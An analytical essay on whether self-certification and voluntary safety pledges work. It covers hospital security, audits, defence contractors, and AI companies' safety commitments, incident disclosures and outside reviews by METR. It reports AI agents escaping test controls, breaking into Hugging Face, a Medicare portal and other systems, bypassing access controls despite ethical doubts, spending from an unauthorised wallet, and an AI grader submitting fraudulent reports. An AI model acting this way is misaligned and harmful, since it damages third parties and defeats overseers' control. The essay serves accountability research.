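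Angst and colleagues also suggest decoupling as an explanation, arguing that some hospitals adopt technology "symbolically", to look responsible. They could not observe this directly, so they used a statistical model to divide hospitals into two classes by how their chances of a breach changed over time. They labelled the class with the steeply rising risk symbolic. In that class, having more security technology was associated with a growing chance of a breach. In the other class, the chance stayed roughly level after 2006. Hospitals in the symbolic class tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, mostly as Angst and colleagues had predicted.

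This is weak evidence of decoupling. The model used breaches to define the classes, so we should expect their breach records to differ, and nobody checked whether the "symbolic" hospitals were really neglecting their tools. If the model is right, the symbolic class was also small, with at most about one hospital in 18. Its estimated chance of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other class's, but only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year.

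Ownership seems to have mattered much more than age or size. Other things being equal, for-profit hospitals had about 83 times higher odds of belonging to the symbolic class. Since one breach at a hospital group was counted for every hospital in the group, breaches at a few for-profit chains could have produced much of this result.

### What happened when hospitals vouched for themselves

From 2011, US hospitals could earn federal payments by attesting that they were making "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which included attesting that they had analysed their security risks. Compared with similar hospitals, those that attested to the first stage had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but they did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation was not linked to deliberate breaches by insiders.

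These estimates combine matching with difference-in-differences, so they are better evidence of a programme effect than a simple comparison would be. The rise in accidental breaches could mean that staff were struggling with new systems, or that hospitals had begun to notice mistakes they used to miss. Judging the programme after one year would have led to a different conclusion about accidental breaches than judging it later.

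Some hospitals may also have attested to more than they had done. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* cites federal audits from 2016 and 2017 in which 86% of organisations had not carried out an in-depth risk analysis and 94% did not manage their risks adequately. All of these organisations were subject to the health-privacy law HIPAA, which required them to analyse their risks. The audits did not specifically cover hospitals that had attested, so we can't tell from them how many attestations were false.

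Even hospitals that comply with security rules may be no safer. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) studied 243 hospitals. Among those with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security.

### What do security certificates add?

ISO 27001 is the information-security counterpart of ISO 14001. It covers how an organisation manages its security risks, so a certificate can be accurate even if the organisation is breached soon afterwards.

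Much of the research on ISO 27001 measures how investors react to it. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found that share prices rose after 111 certification announcements. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found that they fell significantly in an international sample. Even if the results agreed, they would be weak evidence about breaches. Investors might welcome a certificate because it wins contracts, or dislike it because of its cost.

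Companies in the certification business make bolder claims. *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*, published by PECB, which sells certification and training, urges companies to get certified to reduce or eliminate breaches. PECB counts 22,349 certified companies in 2013 and about 24,000 a year later, a tiny share of the world's businesses. If 3% of the companies large enough to suffer a huge breach were certified, and certification made no difference, there would still be a 54% chance that none of the 20 largest breaches involved a certified company.

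Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme launched in 2014, requires five basic technical controls, including firewalls and prompt security updates. An assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire and, for the Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, also tests its systems. The government says organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance.

Insurance claims are better evidence than most surveys by security vendors, because insurers have reason to check that an incident happened before they pay. *The stock market impact of information security* warns that many surveys reflect the agendas of the organisations behind them and exaggerate cybercrime. But claims data leave out uninsured firms and losses too small to claim for. The 92% figure may also partly reflect a selection effect. Small UK organisations can get cyber insurance automatically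 with their certificate, and firms insured this way may be less likely to claim than firms that bought a policy because they were worried. A convincing test would compare certified firms with uncertified ones of the same size and industry that had bought the same cover.

Technology suppliers often offer customers a different kind of assurance, a Service Organization Control (SOC) audit. Schoenfeld (2024) explains in *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* that the American accountants' professional body developed these voluntary audits because firms were keeping their financial systems on outside cloud platforms that hackers could attack. The SOC 2 version covers security. According to a summary of the study by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the audits are mainly for a supplier's corporate customers, not investors. Suppliers usually share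 SOC 2 reports only in confidence, so researchers cannot easily collect them and check which suppliers later had breaches.

Customers also depend on the auditor's independence. *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*, a blog post by the security vendor Bright Defense, reports that the accountants' professional body has warned about arrangements that stop auditors from setting the scope of their work or reporting deficiencies. The post advises buyers to examine a SOC 2 report as evidence rather than treat it as a badge.

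The strongest evidence that audits can prevent breaches comes from audits that listed companies must have by law. Auditors of financial statements also test the computer systems that produce the figures, and a US regulator inspects the auditors' work. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025) examines cases where the regulator had criticised an auditor's testing of these systems, or where an auditor had learned from a breach at another client. Clients of auditors who then improved their testing were significantly less likely to suffer a breach. These clients had not chosen to be more careful, so selection effects are less likely to explain this result than a difference between certified and uncertified firms.

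Liu's result suggests that it matters how thoroughly an auditor tests a company's systems, and that an outside check on the auditor can improve the testing, as it did in Gujarat. The result does not show that voluntary certificates work.

### Why the Pentagon stopped taking contractors' word

The US Defense Department has gone furthest in replacing contractors' own assurances with outside assessments. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet 110 security requirements. At first, they certified their own compliance. In 2019, the department's inspector general found that a group of contractors it examined were not consistently using required safeguards such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

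From late 2020, contractors had to grade themselves and file a score between −203 and 110 with the department. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, filed a score of 104, which would have suggested to anyone relying on it that the company met almost every requirement. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the record until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. We can't tell from one case how far a typical contractor's score was from the truth.

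The department's new scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), has three levels. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Many at the middle level need a certificate from an approved private assessor, and government assessors examine those with the most sensitive information. The department began phasing the scheme into contracts in November 2025, mostly with self-assessments, and scheduled wider use of private assessors for November 2026.

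Contractors choose and pay the private assessors, which gives the assessors a motive to be lenient. But many of the requirements are concrete, such as a second proof of identity at login, so the government could catch lenient assessors by repeating some of their tests.

It is too early to tell whether certified contractors will have fewer breaches. When a contract requires every bidder to have a certificate, the certificate will not help tell them apart. The requirement could still make the group safer by excluding contractors that cannot pass or by forcing them to improve.

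### How the SolarWinds case ended

Companies that are not government contractors face less risk when they overstate their security. SolarWinds, a Texas software company, said in a "Security Statement" on its website that it used strong passwords, controlled access to its systems and followed a recognised security framework. In December 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion software, which up to 18,000 customers had installed.

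The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security in October 2023, alleging that the company's Security Statement misled investors, because employees had described serious weaknesses internally. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim about the Security Statement go ahead. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025 and agreed not to bring it again. It said the decision was at its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

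No court therefore decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. The judge's 2024 ruling means a company can still face a fraud claim over a security page on its website, but the outcome probably made such claims look less threatening to other companies. However, SolarWinds had agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. Both lawsuits followed one of the best-known hacks in history, and a company with an equally inaccurate statement but no publicised breach would be much less likely to be sued.

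### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024, 68 software companies signed the Secure by Design pledge, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA drew up, and many more signed later. Signatories promised to work towards seven goals within a year. These included wider use of multifactor authentication, fewer default passwords, and prompt publication of serious flaws in their products. The pledge is not legally binding, and each company can decide how to demonstrate its progress.

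The pledge is more specific than the Business Roundtable's statement, but without a common measure, outsiders cannot easily rank the companies that signed or compare them with those that did not. Counting the flaws each company publishes would be misleading. Suppose a company used to publish 40 of the 100 serious flaws it found in a year, and after signing it found only 80 and published them all. Its products would have improved and it would have kept its promise, but the number of flaws it published would have doubled.

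A better test would use outcomes that do not depend on a company's openness. Researchers could buy products from companies that signed and from similar companies that did not, and check how many still came with a default password. They would also need to test versions from before May 2024, because companies that had already removed default passwords would have found it easiest to sign.

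## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have kept some of their safety promises, kept others late or only in part, and worded many so loosely that outsiders can't tell whether they were kept. Like the signatories of the Secure by Design pledge, they mostly decide for themselves how to show that they have kept their promises, so published scorecards largely measure what companies write about their safety work. Two of the highest-scoring companies have since faced serious questions about their conduct. But no one can tell whether a good score predicts good behaviour, because too few companies build advanced AI and they disclose too unevenly.

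### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to red-team new models, which means having testers try to make them misbehave, and to look for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They agreed to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. They also made two broader commitments, to research risks to society and to use AI for problems such as climate change.

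The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect their decisions to release a model. A company could therefore keep its promise to test a model even if it found a serious danger and released the model anyway.

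At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to write frontier safety frameworks. In one of these, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. A group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards are enough.

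Promises to slow down are rarer. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and planned to wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. A delay puts a company at a greater disadvantage than signing a pledge does, because competitors can use the time to catch up or pull ahead. However, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway, and it is too soon to know whether the company will keep to these plans.

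### How OpenAI scored 83%

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own published documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

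This method measures what companies disclose more than what they do. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, yet only one of the eight commitments was to publish information. A company could therefore have kept the other seven and scored zero on them because it published no evidence. If two companies each did 24 of the 30 things, but one published evidence of all 24 and the other of only 12, the first would score 80% and the second 40%.

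The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but that figure does not fit the scores they report for individual companies.) A zero could mean that a company protects its weights badly, or that it keeps its defences secret to avoid helping thieves.

The rubric can also be lenient. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

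The companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments, which would be a selection effect opposite to the one among the Business Roundtable's first signatories. But the July group also included most of the largest AI developers, which may have more staff to write about safety. The study did not score companies before they signed, or companies that never signed, so it cannot show whether signing changed anything.

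### How strong are the promises themselves?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded what companies had promised, not whether they had kept their promises. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would have reached 54%, which suggests that most companies could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

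Anthropic's 34% here is consistent with its 80% from Wang and colleagues, because a company can have good evidence that it kept its promises even if it did not promise much.

The wording of the frameworks makes them poor guides to later conduct. Many companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". A company that says it may consider a pause if a model shows dangerous abilities could release such a model after a short meeting without breaking its promise, and nobody could have predicted that decision from the framework. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Several also judge their risks relative to their competitors', which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for improving companies' own risk management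 than for holding them to account.

Newer scorecards also reach mixed conclusions. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an index in which seven experts graded nine companies. Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but the index also found that companies had reversed earlier bans on military use. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry was failing to deal with "existential" threats. The same week, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

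### Seven promises and what became of them

An overall score hides which promises a company kept. These seven are specific enough to follow, at least in part:

| Promise | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Have outsiders test models (OpenAI) | July 2023 | Kept for at least one major model |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws in AI systems (OpenAI) | July 2023 | Partly kept at first, extended later |
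| Test whether models can copy themselves (Meta) | July 2023 | Replaced with a related test |
| Give safety research 20% of computing power (OpenAI) | 2023 | Reportedly never met |
| Publish a safety framework (many companies) | May 2024 | Kept by at least twelve, but some weakened theirs later |
| Publish a policy on disclosing misbehaviour (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Kept within 11 days |
| Disclose cases within set time limits (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Unclear |

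The best evidence for the first is OpenAI's voluntary report for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, in which it named the research groups that had tested its o1 model. METR tested the model's ability to work autonomously, and Apollo tested it for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. A named tester can contradict the company, so this claim is more credible than one about internal tests. But it does not show that OpenAI always tested thoroughly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through internal testing of another model, GPT-4o, in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe.

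A year after the White House commitments, OpenAI was paying outsiders to find flaws in its ordinary software, but not problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer the commitment was so vague that even such a limited scheme arguably met it. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for its rewards, so either the company had widened the scheme by the end of 2024 or the rubric accepted a narrow one. OpenAI eventually launched a separate scheme for misuse of its AI. Woollacott reports in *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* that this scheme still excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine.

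The White House commitments mentioned testing whether a model could copy itself. Meta told Transformer that it did not test for this specifically, but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be considered a step towards self-replication. This is a reasonable argument that the cyberattack test is useful, but Meta had promised to test for self-replication itself.

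OpenAI promised a 20% share of computing power for safety research, but outsiders still have trouble checking whether it kept that promise. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, safety research never received the full 20%. Confirming this would require internal figures on how OpenAI divided its computing power.

Companies can also rewrite a safety framework before it requires them to act. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. A company may have a good reason for a revision, such as learning that an old threshold measured the wrong thing, but outsiders can't tell unless it explains what it changed and why. Some changes are stricter. OpenAI has said that it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", in a statement quoted by the blog thezvi, and that it now requires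 stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. California has since required large developers by law to publish a framework, so having one is no longer a sign that such a company exceeds the law.

OpenAI promised a disclosure policy under pressure. On 4 September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had filled a nearly abandoned German wiki with roughly 17,000 posts. The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a policy in the coming weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* recounts that Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI kept its promise by publishing *Our framework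 for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, though publishing a policy is one of the easiest promises for a company to keep.

The policy includes a new promise to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. More complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, can take longer. In mid-October OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had discovered in August or September, so those three took more than six business days to publish. This may not have broken the promise, because OpenAI decides which cases need investigating and therefore which limit applies. The company did publish a case from 6 October within eight business days of the incident.

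### What OpenAI disclosed, and how late

OpenAI began listing its agents' misbehaviour after its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The models had escaped the controls on a test, gained access to the internet and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they accessed some private data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page described 19 cases by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

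In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning, but it went ahead. A second AI model, which graded the agent's work, marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Such grades can train a model to break rules. Another agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In the most recent case, from October, an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

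OpenAI told Axios that it had lacked adequate security controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. It has since stopped its models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring for misbehaviour. Many security experts have argued that basic measures could have prevented many of the incidents.

Self-reporting was a good sign among US plants, but plants were less likely to keep a promise to police themselves if they had made it under threat from regulators. OpenAI faced pressure of a different kind, since one victim and a group of outside researchers had already exposed its agents' behaviour when it made its commitment. Its disclosures are too recent to show whether its conduct has improved.

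The breach of an Australian government website shows how slowly news of an incident can reach its victim. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get data from another Australian agency, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what followed, using documents released to parliament:

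| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

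OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, which may explain much of the first 54 days of the delay. The four weeks or more between recording the breach and telling the agency are harder to justify. OpenAI then wrote to an address for public tip-offs, and the Australian side was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything.

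The breach was serious, but it did not clearly break any of the promises described above, so a good record of keeping those promises would not rule out failures like this one. The White House commitments focused on making products safe before public release, and this agent was internal. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only if a model had reached the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI had not yet published its time limits for disclosure, which in any case concern telling the public, not the victim. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web notes that an episode like the one on the German wiki fits neither category cleanly.

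### The states' case against OpenAI

In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI led people to think ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while undermining safety in pursuit of profit, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and they cite the company's misbehaving agents.

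Consumer-protection laws forbid companies from misleading customers, so a state can sue over a misleading safety claim even where no law sets a safety standard. The US government used the same approach against TRUSTe, which settled. For OpenAI, this makes a false safety claim riskier than breaking the White House commitments, which carried no penalty.

OpenAI's reply includes an over-compliance claim. The company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, but accepted that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before then. The watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

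The lawsuits are allegations, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI did. They are also weak evidence of how it compares with other companies, because ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the states, and would attract more complaints than its competitors even if it were equally safe. But if the cases go to trial, the states may be able to obtain internal test results and compare them with what the company told the public, which was not possible in any of the scorecards.

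### Did higher scores go with better conduct?

At first glance, companies that scored well on safety promises do not seem to have behaved better afterwards. OpenAI ranked first for keeping the White House commitments, but has since disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour and faced lawsuits from eight states. Anthropic scored highest for its safety framework and led the 2026 index, but the index also criticised its military work, including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, and that even that use would not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

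These examples don't show that high scorers behave worse. The companies with the most advanced models tend to have the highest scores, and they have far more opportunities to cause harm than the low scorers, some of which barely develop models at all. Suppose a high-scoring company has one serious incident in every 100 million agent runs, and a low-scoring one has one in every 20 million. If the first company carries out 2 billion runs and the second 100 million, the first will have 20 incidents and the second five, even though each of the first company's runs is five times safer.

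Uneven disclosure adds to this problem because companies that look harder for incidents find more, as with workplace injuries and data breaches. OpenAI's page lists what it found in a huge review and chose to publish, while other companies may not have looked. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Ranking companies by their published incidents would therefore penalise the more open ones.

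Even with perfect records, there would be too few companies to give a clear answer. If the true correlation between companies' scores and their later conduct were 0.4, which would make the scores moderately useful, a study of the nine companies in the 2026 index would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant relationship. An 80% chance would require about 47 companies, and Stelling and colleagues found only 12 with published frameworks. Following the same companies for longer would help less than it might seem, because a company's conduct in one year is related to its conduct in the next.

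Better data could still reduce the uncertainty. Companies would need to use the same definition of an incident and publish the number of agent runs, the share they reviewed, and the dates when each incident happened, was discovered and was reported to the victim. Researchers could then compare rates instead of totals and check whether companies were finding and reporting problems faster. They would also need to score the companies before looking at their later conduct, and keep copies of old frameworks so that companies could not change their promises unnoticed.

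Victims and outside researchers could help estimate how many incidents are missing from a company's list. Suppose a company has disclosed 20 incidents that affected other organisations, and those organisations have independently discovered ten, five of which are on the company's list. The company has disclosed half of the incidents others found, so the true total may be about 40. This estimate would be too low if publicity from outside discoveries prompted the company's disclosures, as it did with the wiki. It would be more reliable if the organisations reported their findings to a neutral body before the company knew about them.

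Researchers could also partly get around the shortage of companies by comparing promises within each company, much as Vidovic and Khanna compared plants within firms. They could list every specific promise on the day a company makes it, note whether it has a deadline and whether an outsider can check it, and record the outcome later. If the same company kept its checkable promises more often than its other ones, differences between careful and careless companies could not explain the gap. However, companies may make checkable promises mainly when they already expect to keep them.

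## How could AI companies' safety reports be verified?

At present, outsiders can verify an AI company's safety report only as far as the company lets them. The most detailed reviews come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and has seen several companies' internal material. Its reviews of Anthropic suggest that a company can be right about its overall level of risk and still publish too little evidence to prove it. California and the EU can already fine companies for false statements about safety, and New York will be able to from January 2027. Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

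### What AI lacks

AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, which let researchers compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms. California's law SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but the office will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027, so readers won't be able to tell which companies had the incidents.

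There are also too few AI companies for the statistical comparisons that worked for factories, and their products change faster than anyone can review them. METR's November 2026 review of one part of Anthropic's risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July, 113 days earlier.

The harms that worry people most may be too rare for a company's record to show whether it is careful. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The careful company has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has about a 60% chance. Someone who initially thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless would, after ten years without a catastrophe, put the chance that it is careful at only about 60%.

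A verifier therefore has to measure something that happens more often, such as how reliably a company's monitoring catches an agent that breaks the rules. An auditor could test this by planting examples of misbehaviour in the company's logs. If the monitoring caught 150 out of 200, its detection rate for cases of that kind would probably lie between 69% and 81%. The result would be weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour the auditor had not thought of.

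### What METR found in Anthropic's report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, or pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check it against the records behind it, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but did not change its conclusions.

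The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. The main reason for agreeing with the report therefore weakens with each more capable model, which matters to anyone using the report to predict what happens next.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A verdict of "low risk" is uninformative if the methods would produce it whether the risk was low or high.

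The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public report would have concluded. Anthropic may have had a legitimate reason to withhold the examples, since showing what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it. But an outsider who hasn't seen them can't tell whether the company withheld them for that reason or to avoid embarrassment.

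An earlier review had a similar outcome. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

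Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it had learned from earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of ten people, a mistake like that would move the result by ten percentage points.

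The miscounted answer was a factual error that anyone with the survey responses could have caught. Whether Anthropic learned much about catastrophic risk from the survey was a matter of expert judgement. An auditor can settle factual disputes fairly easily, but on matters of judgement can only offer another opinion, though perhaps a better-informed one.

### More access, more redactions

METR's access has varied. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. The October 2026 reviewers had only the internal report.

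Anthropic has since offered much more. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can redact information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

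In November, METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had seen extensive internal data, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

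METR therefore learned more from the extra access than the public did. Readers of the October review could see everything the reviewers wanted to say, but readers of the November review had to trust METR's reading of evidence they couldn't see. METR said much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Public and private reports can differ in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research significantly, but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, the company's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement matched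 Anthropic's best estimate, so a fact-checker would probably have passed it, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

In its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

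Preparing for outside review can also improve a company's records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what its models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while gathering material to share with METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

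Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that catches three-quarters of all incidents would still find all four known ones about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The people who designed the new search also knew what the four looked like, which may have made them easier to catch than unfamiliar incidents.

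### What a full audit would cover

AI companies currently negotiate the terms of reviews with their reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard kind of audit instead. Several of the paper's dozens of contributors work for groups such as METR and Apollo Research that assess AI companies. These contributors have an interest in seeing audits spread, but they know from experience what current reviews miss.

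The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a system pursuing the wrong goal; theft of a model or of users' data; and broader social effects, such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check whether the company's claims were true, and then judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The second step is needed because a company could describe lax policies truthfully.

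Auditors would examine the whole company, including its hardware, its internal use of AI and how its leaders make safety decisions. Auditors who looked only at the public version of a model would have missed the four recent break-ins by Claude, which happened during internal tests, and the recent break-in to Australia's Medicare portal by an internal OpenAI agent.

To verify a safety report, auditors would need access to models' internal workings, training processes, governance records and staff. They would also see how a company divides its computing power, which could settle disputes such as whether OpenAI gave safety research the 20% it had promised. Especially sensitive material might go only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

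Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI.
- **Level 2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The most advanced developers should aim for it soon.
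- **Level 3** would take still less on trust, but is not yet feasible.
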